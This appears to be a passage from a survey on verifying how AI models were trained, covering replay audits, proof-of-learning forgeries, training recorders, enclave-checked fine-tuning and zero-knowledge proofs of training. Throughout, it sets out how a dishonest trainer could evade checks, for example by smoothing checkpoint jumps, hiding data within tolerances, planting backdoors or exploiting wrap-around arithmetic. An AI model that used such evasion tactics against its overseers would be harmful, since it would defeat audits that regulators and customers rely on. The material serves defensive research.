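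Sampling works badly against a trainer who needs only a few false updates. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false updates, the verifier has to check 26% of the run, and this rises to 95% of the run if there is only one. In Berghoff's example, a verifier who checks 50 of 2,500 segments has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the five false ones.

The formula also counts false updates but ignores how much damage each one does. A trainer who spreads 250 hidden documents over 250 updates has a 92% risk of detection, compared with 1% if all the documents are in a single large batch. Berghoff describes a stronger version of this trick, in which the trainer declares an ordinary number of updates between two checkpoints but actually runs many more, on undisclosed data. Only a replay of that segment would reveal this. The verifier could favour segments where the weights or performance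 changed unusually much, but Berghoff notes that a trainer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the jump, though this would make those segments false too.

### Proof of learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aims to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief can copy the finished weights, but only the original trainer has the record of the training that produced them, so the record is evidence that its holder did the computing. The paper therefore defines a forgery as a record that passes the check but took less computing to produce than the honest one. To save computation, the verifier mainly replays the updates that changed the weights most.

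Attacks followed within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) assumed an attacker who has the finished weights and can modify the training data, which Jia and colleagues' rules allowed. Such an attacker can add faint noise to the examples so that training on them moves the weights in a chosen direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined records that pass verification despite containing at least one update that honest training could not have produced, a risk of checking only part of a run.

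Re-running a segment of training can expose checkpoints that do not follow from the listed data, if the verifier picks the right segment. It cannot expose a record in which every update is genuine but the attacker worked backwards from the finished weights to find data or starting weights that produce them. Choi and colleagues give a crude example, in which the attacker declares the finished weights to be the starting weights. To rule out such records, the protocol has to limit which training runs count as valid.

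### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues defined the broader problem, proof of training data, as finding a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The protocol must withstand any feasible attack, including one that costs more than an honest training run.

Their defence against working backwards is to take the choice of starting weights and batch order away from the trainer. Both come from a seed that depends on the data:

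s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose, to allow more than one experiment on the same data. Suppose an attacker alters one pixel of one X-ray to push the weights in a useful direction. This changes the X-ray's hash and therefore the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data. The model then trains on the altered X-ray at a different step and with different weights, so the attacker would have to design the data before knowing what those weights will be. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

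The trainer could still invent checkpoints and hope that the verifier replays other segments. Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheap test that covers every segment. A model does slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on comparable unseen ones, and the advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and weights W, they measure

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

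The held-out data are the last examples in the order set by the seed, so the trainer cannot pick them. If the trainer reported the transcript honestly, M is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained d. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in published models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models, though it seemed weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment adds 1.3% to the computation needed for the training run.

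The test exposed transcripts spliced together from two runs, checkpoints made by averaging others, and segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the declared data. It cannot detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Replay can detect such data if the verifier replays the right segment. When a trainer secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the replayed weights clearly differed from the recorded ones. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. They could not yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Their seed also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training, so nobody can hash the data beforehand.

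### Why identical code gives different numbers

Replay checks training by comparing numbers, but even an honest replay often gives slightly different ones. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

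A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and then combines the partial results. Cankaya gives several reasons why the grouping can vary. The chip fixes the smallest groups, which differ between chip generations. Above that level, how the software divides the work depends on its version and the shape of the data, so a different batch size can change the result. Some programs also let the units add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run.

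Only this last cause is truly random. In Cankaya's experiments, trained models gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software used the shared totals. Updating the software library from one major version to another changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

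A verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA processor on an ordinary computer. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. These experiments did not cover training, where shared totals are more common, although Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer methods that avoid them.

### Tolerances and forced determinism

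Many schemes simply accept small differences. Choi and colleagues compare the replay error with the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the two ends of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the result of the replay, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Honest trainers fail the check if the verifier sets ε too low, and a cheating trainer can pass if it is too high.

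Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much manipulation a dishonest trainer can hide. They chose 100 questions that a model with four billion weights got right by a narrow margin, then distorted its training to flip those answers as far as each kind of check allowed. With no check, 86% of the answers flipped, and the overfitting test alone did not reduce that figure. A limit on the distance between weights stopped the attack when the trainer recorded every update, but let through 31% of the flips when it recorded every 400th and all of them when it recorded every 2,000th. Final test scores did not reveal this kind of manipulation. An image classifier they had altered scored 93.06%, against 93.14% for the honestly trained version.

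In their own check, the verifier replays a segment and computes the gradients at the replayed and the recorded endpoint on the same batch. It then examines the whole spread of differences, because an average can hide a large change in a few weights. To set limits that allow for honest differences, they ran the same training on ten types of processor and tripled the largest differences. None of the 100 answers flipped under this check, even with 2,000 updates between records. In the worst case, when they applied limits set on one dataset to another, the check rejected 1.1% of honest segments. The researchers who ran these comparisons also designed the method that performed best, and they tested the rival checks as simple limits without rebuilding the complete systems.

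The alternative is to force both parties to get identical results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer record which way it rounded certain intermediate results, so that an auditor with a different processor can round them the same way. This produced exact matches for an image classifier and for GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA processor. Each party puts its weights into a Merkle tree. If the trees differ at the end, the parties compare them halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on. For 50,000 updates, 16 comparisons identify the first disputed one, and a judge can rerun that update alone to see who was right.

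In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the approach that uses rounding records required about 1,149 times as much storage as their own method and added 4.75 times as much computing, because the trainer has to record rounding throughout the model even when changing only a small part of it.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid both the numerical problem and most of the storage by replaying updates on the trainer's own machine during training. The replay runs the same code on the same chips moments after the original update, when the earlier weights are easy to recover. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly for research, so that a paper's readers can check which data a model was trained on without repeating the run.

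A recording program runs alongside the training and writes a tape, a file of signed records. The opening record contains hashes of the starting weights and of the update program, the share of updates to check, and a one-time number that identifies the run. For every update, the recorder then does the following:

1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, called a sketch, together with a hash of the optimiser state and hashes of the batch.
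2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new optimiser hash.
3. It computes a random number from a hash of the one-time number, the previous record and the new entries. If the number falls below the agreed share, usually 1%, the recorder checks the update.
4. To check, it restores the earlier weights and optimiser state, runs the declared update program on the batch, and compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.
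5. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous one, and discards the signing key.

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can edit an old record without breaking the chain. The random number comes after the recorder has fixed the outcome of the update, so the trainer cannot behave honestly only when a check is due.

A trainer might try to hide data inside the update program. The recorder therefore uses the compiled program, which takes only the weights, the optimiser state and the batch as input, and measures its size. A large secret dataset would make the program conspicuously big.

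#### The weight sketch

At every update, the recorder multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with few columns. It stores a hash of the product θQ, called a sketch, because copying all the weights into the tape would make it enormous. For example, if Q has a single column, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sketch of a row of four weights is half their sum. If the trainer secretly raises one weight by 0.2, the sketch rises by 0.1 unless the trainer also lowers the other weights by 0.2 in total.

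Liu and Sharma prove the general rule that if Q has l columns, any change to a row that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights. A cheat therefore either changes the sketch or must alter more weights, which makes the single-weight check more likely to find it. They also trained a model to change its behaviour without changing the sketch, and every altered model they report still failed the check.

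#### Asking whether a text was in the data

The recorder stores one hash of each whole batch and a fingerprint of every run of L consecutive tokens, where L is agreed in advance. To check whether a particular text, such as a test question, was in the training data, a verifier computes the text's fingerprints and looks for them on the tape.

Liu and Sharma consider two ways a trainer might cheat. It might train on undeclared data, such as test questions, or falsely claim to have left a text out. The system can detect both if the verifier has the model and the training data, but it protects only against undeclared data if the verifier has just the finished model. A search that finds nothing is convincing only when combined with the sampled replays, which make it unlikely that the trainer also used batches missing from the tape. Like the exact hash matching described earlier, the search misses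 paraphrases and translations.

These fingerprints leak text in much the same way as the searchable eight-word runs described earlier. But here the developer cannot limit the number of questions, because a known formula turns tokens into fingerprints, and anyone who has the tape and part of a document can calculate the rest of the document directly.

#### Results and limits

Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced sequences in the training data of a model with 100 million weights. When they checked 1% of updates, the detection rate matched the theory almost exactly, and detection was nearly certain for the amounts of poisoned data that earlier research had found effective. The overfitting test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data. But Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for sampling. If a trainer confines the changes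 to two updates, the formula gives a 2% chance of detection. A single false update could replace all the weights with those of another model. A verifier might notice the sudden jump if it had checkpoints from before and after that update, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues.

The recorder added little enough time and memory to be practical. When training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two NVIDIA H100 processors, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to about 2 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Someone can check the tape by reading it once from start to finish, using a small, constant amount of memory.

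A trainer could also retry until it passes. With 100 false updates it passes 37% of the time, so it would need about three attempts on average, and with 300 it would need about twenty. Liu and Sharma therefore require the verifier to register every run at the start and to treat an abandoned run as a failure.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. A replay catches any change to the optimiser state, so the formula holds for cheating that alters that state. But a trainer could restore the honest optimiser state and edit only the weights, in a way the sketch does not detect. Only the check of one random weight could then catch the edit. If Q had 100 columns, such an edit might change as few as 101 of 2.02 billion weights, and the chance of catching it in any one update would be about one in 20 million. The evidence that such edits are useless to a cheat comes from experiments,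 not from the proof.

The system also depends on the recorder, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. The recorder's attestor program holds the signing keys, and its code is scrambled so that the trainer cannot read or change it. If the trainer extracted the keys, it could sign a tape for a run that never happened. A cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly would remove the need to trust the attestor, but would take much more computation. Liu and Sharma tested the software by instructing an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid but false tape, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and the eight-hour test is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do in months.

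### Checking a fine-tuning service

Many organisations pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Some providers never release the weights, so the customer cannot re-run any of the training itself. For this case, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the training run into blocks, for instance four neighbouring layers of the model over eight consecutive updates. The provider records the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. After the training, the customer picks some blocks to be re-run in an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. A block fits into the enclave, but a whole large model would not. The customer learns only whether the results match.

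Recording slowed the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, by 18% to 36%, and that of Qwen3-14B by 11% to 28%. The slowdown was smaller with larger blocks. For Llama, the provider had to keep 131 to 201 gigabytes of records per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, 400,000 examples would need 26 to 39 terabytes.

Working in blocks lets the customer aim its checks at a particular threat. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider replaces 10% of the training examples, re-running a random 20% of all blocks has only a 36% chance of detecting it, while re-running 10% of the blocks in which data enter the model has a 98% chance. Even a customer who re-runs half of all blocks has only a 50% to 75% chance of detecting changes to 10% of the weights in a single step, depending on the block size. Jin and colleagues advise customers to start checking only after training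 has finished, since a provider that watches early checks may learn which blocks the customer tends to check.

OVIG suits a customer who can publish the starting model and the data. The provider commits to its checkpoints on a blockchain, and a committee replays segments of the run selected by public randomness. Su and colleagues modelled a run of one million updates to 25 million weights, with a record every 2,000 updates. Auditing 5% of the 500 segments added 14.3% to the computing cost. The provider also pays a deposit, which it loses if a segment fails. At that audit rate, a provider that falsifies one segment is caught only 5% of the time, so the deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In their example it had to be about $493 if the committee audits 5% of segments and about $2,436 if it audits 1%. This deters a provider that wants to save on computing, but one that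 has been paid a large sum to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose the deposit.

*ReplayAudit* (November 2026) uses measurements from the training run to decide which segments of a fine-tuning job to replay. This finds more cheating than random sampling does if the cheating leaves visible signs. But Berghoff's warning about smoothed-out jumps applies here too, so a verifier would be wise to replay some random segments as well.

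### Who sees the data and the weights

The main difference between these schemes, for an organisation with secrets to protect, is who carries out the replay.

| Scheme | Who replays | Who sees the data and weights | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier | The verifier sees the data, the checkpoints and the code | The verifier's discretion |
| Liu and Sharma | The recorder on the trainer's machine | The verifier sees the starting and finished weights and the tape, but needs neither the data nor the code | The obfuscated attestor |
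| Su and colleagues | A committee | The committee sees the data and the sampled checkpoints | An honest majority of the committee |
| Jin and colleagues | An enclave at the provider | The provider sees everything, and the customer never sees the weights | The enclave's hardware |

In the hospital case, the group already has the X-rays, so a replay on its own computers would expose no patient data to anyone new, but it would give the group the developer's weights. A regulator doing the replay would need access to both the X-rays and the weights. Berghoff points out that sampling limits the exposure, because the developer reveals only the batches in the chosen segments. Choi and colleagues also suggest running the replay on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no network connection. The developer would hand over only hashes at first, and bring in the data and weights when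 the verifier replays a segment on the cluster.

The verifier also needs hardware that can run the segment, which may be unrealistic for a model trained on thousands of specialised chips. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer re-run the chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and the two repeat this until the segment is small enough to run on the verifier's own machines.

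## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Checking training by replay requires somebody to see the data and the weights, or to trust an enclave or a protected program on the trainer's machine. The developer can instead provide a zero-knowledge proof of training, which reveals neither the data nor the weights. In most designs, anyone can check the proof within seconds. The proof covers every update, so a single false update makes it fail, whereas a verifier who replays 1% of the updates would probably miss it. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than the training, which has so far limited the method to small models and light fine-tuning.

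### The statement that the developer proves

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the statement as three conditions that must all hold:

- C_D = Com(D; ρ)
- C_M = Com(M; r)
- M = Train(D)

Com(m; r) is a commitment to m made with the random string r. The commitments C_D and C_M are public. The data D, the weights M and the random strings ρ and r are the witness, which stays secret. Melissaris and colleagues apply this to one training method, but the same three conditions work for any training algorithm.

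In the hospital case, C_D commits to the 400,000 X-rays. The hospital group has the images, so if the developer shares ρ, the group can recompute C_D and confirm that the commitment covers exactly its own archive. If the developer then trained on a thousand extra images, the resulting model would not equal Train(D), and the developer could not produce a valid proof.

Train must specify the training procedure completely, including the architecture, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update), the starting weights and the order of the data. If the starting weights were not fixed, the developer could use the crude forgery that Choi and colleagues described and declare the finished weights to be the starting weights. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover and the verifier agree in advance on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimisation algorithm and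 the learning rates.

### One training step as equations

The proof system needs the training as a list of equations that contain only additions and multiplications. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w·x for an input x. The correct answer is y, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 1/4. With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 10, one training step gives four equations:

1. Prediction: p = w·x, so p = 6.
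2. Error: e = p − y, so e = −4.
3. Gradient: g = e·x, so g = −8.
4. Update: 4·(w − w′) = g, so the new weight w′ is 5.

With the new weight, the model predicts 10, which is correct. If the developer claimed that w′ was 6, the left side of the last equation would be −12 and the proof would fail. The developer commits to all these values and proves that the equations hold without revealing the values.

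A real network uses the same kinds of equations, with matrices in place of single numbers. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input A by its weights W to get Z = WA. The backward pass (backpropagation) starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. If G_Z is the gradient for Z, the gradient for the weights is G_Z·Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The new weights are W′ = W − η·G_Z·Aᵀ, where η is the learning rate.

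Between the layers, networks apply functions that are not sums or products. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sun and colleagues handle it by having the prover also commit to the absolute value Z′ of each number and to a sign S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then describe both passes:

- Z = Z′·(2S − 1)
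- A = Z′·S
- G_Z = G_A·S

Here A is the output of ReLU and G_A is its gradient. For Z = −3, the prover commits to Z′ = 3 and S = 0. The first equation gives 3·(−1) = −3, and the other two set the output and the gradient to zero, as ReLU requires. The prover must also show that S is always 0 or 1 and that Z′ is never negative.

For more complicated functions, designers use lookups. The prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table.

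#### Checking billions of multiplications

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can check the result in about 12 short rounds with a method called sumcheck, which most of the systems below use. For example, suppose the prover has committed to the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives the four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

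1. The prover adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, the line 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a at random, say 5, where the line gives 23. The prover sends f(5, b) = 11 + b, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
3. The verifier picks b at random, say 7, which gives 18. The prover opens the commitment to show that f(5, 7) is indeed 18.

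If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the value of a where the false line crosses the true one. Proof systems often choose from about 2^255 values, so this practically never happens. For a matrix product, the verifier first uses random numbers to combine all the entries into one, which is a sum of 4,096 = 2^12 terms. Each round halves the number of terms.

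### Folding many steps into one proof

A training run with 50,000 updates would produce 50,000 proofs, each linking a commitment to the weights before an update with a commitment to the weights after it. But checking a proof is also a computation, so the developer can write the check as equations and prove that too.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a system called Kaizen. After each update, the developer proves that the update was correct and that they hold a valid proof for all earlier updates, back to the starting weights. The verifier checks only the latest proof, which is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of updates. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how many updates to run.

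*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead combines the proofs in pairs, then combines the resulting proofs in pairs, until one is left. For 50,000 updates this takes 16 rounds, and several machines can share the work.

Sun and colleagues reduce the number of proofs before any folding by stacking all the matrix multiplications from many layers and updates and proving them together. The prover has already committed to the values that pass between layers, so it does not need to prove the operations in the order they ran during training.

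### Whole numbers and rounded numbers

These proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. Results that reach p wrap around to 0, like hours on a clock. The calculations are exact, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Graphics processors use floating-point numbers, whose rounding causes the mismatches between honest replays described earlier.

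The usual compromise is fixed-point arithmetic. The developer multiplies every number by a scale such as 2^14 = 16,384 and rounds to a whole number, so 0.1 becomes 1,638. The product of two scaled numbers includes the scale twice, so the developer must divide it by 16,384, drop the remainder, and prove that each division was done correctly.

Melissaris and colleagues show how a dishonest developer can exploit the wrap-around. To prove that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with a remainder of 1, the developer shows that 7 = 2·3 + 1. But if p were 97, the developer could also claim that the answer is 52 with no remainder, because 2·52 = 104, which wraps around to 7. The verifier therefore also needs proof that the answer is no larger than 97/2. In their application, a similar trick could reverse the result of a comparison, so the developer could pass off a model that the training algorithm would never have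 chosen. They warn that this weakness affects zero-knowledge systems for machine learning generally.

The proof certifies a fixed-point calculation, which differs from ordinary training on a graphics processor. Small differences build up over thousands of updates, so the developer has to release the weights from the fixed-point run. Melissaris and colleagues found that fixed-point training changed accuracy by at most 1% for the models they tested. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a 2–3% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Its method also accepts a small error in each updated weight. Su and colleagues showed how much a dishonest trainer can hide within such tolerances when a verifier checks training by replaying it.

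Researchers proposed two ways around the problem in 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, keep the finite field but write the rules of floating-point arithmetic as equations in it. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and prove that the processor multiplied, added and rounded correctly. This lets the proof cover the calculation the processor actually performed. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

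In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) let both prover and verifier round their numbers instead of working in a finite field. The verifier accepts a result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer and almost always rejects one further away than a larger distance Δ. Rounding makes cheating easier, because a false line only has to come close to the true one at the verifier's random point, rather than cross it. A dishonest prover could also shrink its error a little in every round.

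Bitan and colleagues solved this for sumcheck alone, and Das and colleagues extended the solution to whole calculations with many layers. Das and colleagues choose the random points on a circle in the complex plane, where they can bound the errors, and work backwards from the input to decide how much error each check may allow. The number of extra digits the parties need grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which could be a burden for a calculation as long as a training run. Das and colleagues proved their result mathematically but have not tested it on training.

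### What the systems have cost

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues published the first practical protocols for zero-knowledge proofs of training. The protocols were for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Policharla, one of the researchers, reports in a 2024 summary, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, that proving a run on 4 gigabytes of data took about 4,000 times as much computation as the training, and that the proof was less than a tenth of the size of the data.

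Later work on language models has concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each large weight matrix W, the trainer adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and adjusts only those. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, the trainer adjusts about 66,000 numbers rather than 16.8 million. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes VeriLoRA, a system for proving such updates, in its comparison.

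| System and year | Source | What the trainer proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2023 | Policharla | A whole run on 4 GB of data | About 4,000 times the training |
| zkDL, 2023 | Sun and colleagues | One update of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One update of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, on 16 images, folded with all earlier updates | 15 minutes |
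| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA update on texts of 2,048 tokens, for a model it does not name | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | Xia and colleagues | One LoRA update of a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| ZKBoost, 2026 | Melissaris and colleagues | A whole run that built 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes |

These times cannot be used to rank the designs because they come from different machines and proof systems. zkDL and Kaizen, for instance, trained different networks, and Kaizen's 15-minute time is for a proof that stays the same size throughout the run. The older systems still matter because they showed that developers can prove full training of a neural network, in which every weight changes. ZkAudit, which also lets auditors ask questions about committed data, did this for an image network with 3.5 million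 weights.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a complete training run of VGG-11, with every update over 150 passes through its data, would take 118,671 hours, or about 13 and a half years. At Kaizen's speed, proving the hospital developer's 50,000 updates would take 17 months, even if its model were as small as VGG-11 and its larger batches added no proving time.

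Proving fine-tuning is closer to being practical. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 10,000 LoRA updates to a model with 13 billion weights would take about 29 days on one processor, compared with about 40 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. The developer could shorten this by proving many updates at once on different processors, since each proof needs only the weights before and after its own update. However, VeriLoRA has demonstrated proofs of single updates, and a full certificate would also need folding.

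Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the slowness:

- Numbers in a finite field often have about 256 bits, while AI chips work fastest with 16 bits or fewer.
- The proof must account for every intermediate value, so proving one LoRA update of a model with 7 billion weights takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes only because the prover handles one layer at a time.
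- The prover has to commit to almost all of these values and later open the commitments.

In one set of measurements, the slowest part changed with the proof system and the length of the text, so a chip that speeds up one operation may save little time overall. Memory can matter more than speed, since a model with 13 billion weights did not fit on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

#### Checking the result of training without repeating it

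ZKBoost needs less computation partly because the prover does not repeat the training inside the proof. It applies to XGBoost, a widely used method for tables of data such as loan applications. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each new tree corrects the mistakes of the ones before. To find the best question at each point, the training program compares many candidates and repeatedly sorts the data.

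Melissaris and colleagues start from the finished trees. The prover shows which branch each record ends up in, adds up the records' gradients for each branch, and shows that every question in the tree was the best available. A developer with many processors could check the trees in parallel, because their order doesn't matter. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes these checks only if the training algorithm would have produced it.

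The experiments used three datasets, the largest of which had tens of thousands of records. The times in the table are for a fast local network. On a slower one, the proofs took 32 to 93 minutes, and the parties exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes. The verifier has to take part throughout and cannot use the proof to convince anyone else, so a developer would need a separate session with each regulator or customer.

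### Proving that every record was allowed

A proof of training ties the weights to a committed dataset but does not show that the developer was allowed to use the records in it. Two projects added checks for this. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof for each update also shows that every example in the batch comes from the committed dataset and that the batches stay within the quotas described earlier. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash of a policy file containing its rules, including the permitted licences and the versions of the filtering code.

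The trainer can choose batches in two ways. With public sampling, a published seed determines every batch, so a verifier can work out which records the trainer used at each step. With private sampling, the trainer proves that the records belong to the dataset without revealing which ones they are. Outsiders then cannot recreate the selection, and the trainer could try many secret seeds and keep the one whose order of examples suits it best. A trainer can alternate between the two to get some of the benefits of both.

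*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank might break privacy law by showing the records as evidence. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to the records it has authorised, and the company publishes a commitment to its training data and later a proof of training. Without seeing the records, an auditor can then verify that the training was correct and check whether each training record is in the authorised set. The second check uses the zero-knowledge sets of Micali and colleagues.

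Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit card customers, with simple regression models and up to 23 pieces of information per customer. Proving one update took about 3 seconds and checking it took about half a second. However large the bank's dataset was, the authorisation test added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, or about 5 megabytes and just over a second for a batch of 256 records.

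The protocol has a significant gap because Sharma assumes, but does not prove, that its two commitments contain the same data. The training proof uses a commitment to the data column by column (all the incomes, then all the ages), while the authorisation test uses a commitment with one row per customer. A dishonest company could therefore put authorised customers' records into the rows and stolen records into the columns. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

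The thesis also describes a mistake that Sharma found and corrected in the original verifier for linear regression, which did not check that the errors used to compute the gradients matched the labels in the data. In the single-weight example above, this would mean leaving out the second equation, so the developer could choose any error and move the weight anywhere. The proof would still be valid, but it would prove a weaker statement than its readers believed. Outsiders who rely on such proofs therefore need somebody to check the equations as well as the proof.

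### Proofs about the finished model

Some researchers avoid the cost of proving training by proving something about the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe their system as a proof of training for large language models, but its statement differs from the three conditions above. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable values.
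2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer proves that the committed weights reach a certain value on those texts.

This statement does not include the training data. If the hospital developer had also trained on forbidden images, the proof would still succeed and might even show a better result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not cover how the trainer produced the weights and should not be treated as a guarantee of a model's provenance. They suggest that an auditor could look for memorised texts, on which the model's loss is unusually low, but this is a form of membership inference, described as unreliable in the opening section.

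The proof is still useful because the developer cannot tune the model to the test after committing to it. Proving also takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They measured the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer.

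Tan and colleagues also examine the finished model, but test it on its committed training data. They measure how much the loss on those data rises when they repeatedly nudge the weights in unfavourable directions. A sharp rise suggests the model will do poorly on new data. In their experiments, this measure flagged overfitted models and models with planted backdoors that test accuracy missed. A proof for VGG-11 took 89 minutes, about 1/80,000 of the time they estimate for proving its training step by step. The proof does not rule out that the developer also used other data.

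### A proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe developers could verify even the largest training runs by combining zero-knowledge proofs with the random sampling used in replay. Their main motivation is legal. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators currently rely on developers to report this number.

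Their protocol has five parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one full update on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the processors hash the intermediate results of every layer at every update, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain.
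4. A device that the auditor installs on the network cables hashes the messages that the developer's machines send one another.
5. After the developer has fixed part of the chain, the auditor picks updates and random entries within them. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats those updates and proves in zero knowledge that the entries are correct and match the earlier hashes.

The network device is there because the developer produces all the other evidence itself, and could publish a consistent set of hashes for a calculation unrelated to the real run. Tying the hashes to messages that passed between machines makes this much harder. As a weaker alternative, the developer could use a network card that signs its own records.

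An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries in a sampled result will almost certainly notice if 1% of the entries are wrong, but has only a 37% chance of noticing if 0.01% are wrong, by the formula from the previous section. The auditor also samples only some updates, so the protocol no longer guarantees that a single false update will make the proof fail.

The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Each proof then carries a running total, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total passes the limit.

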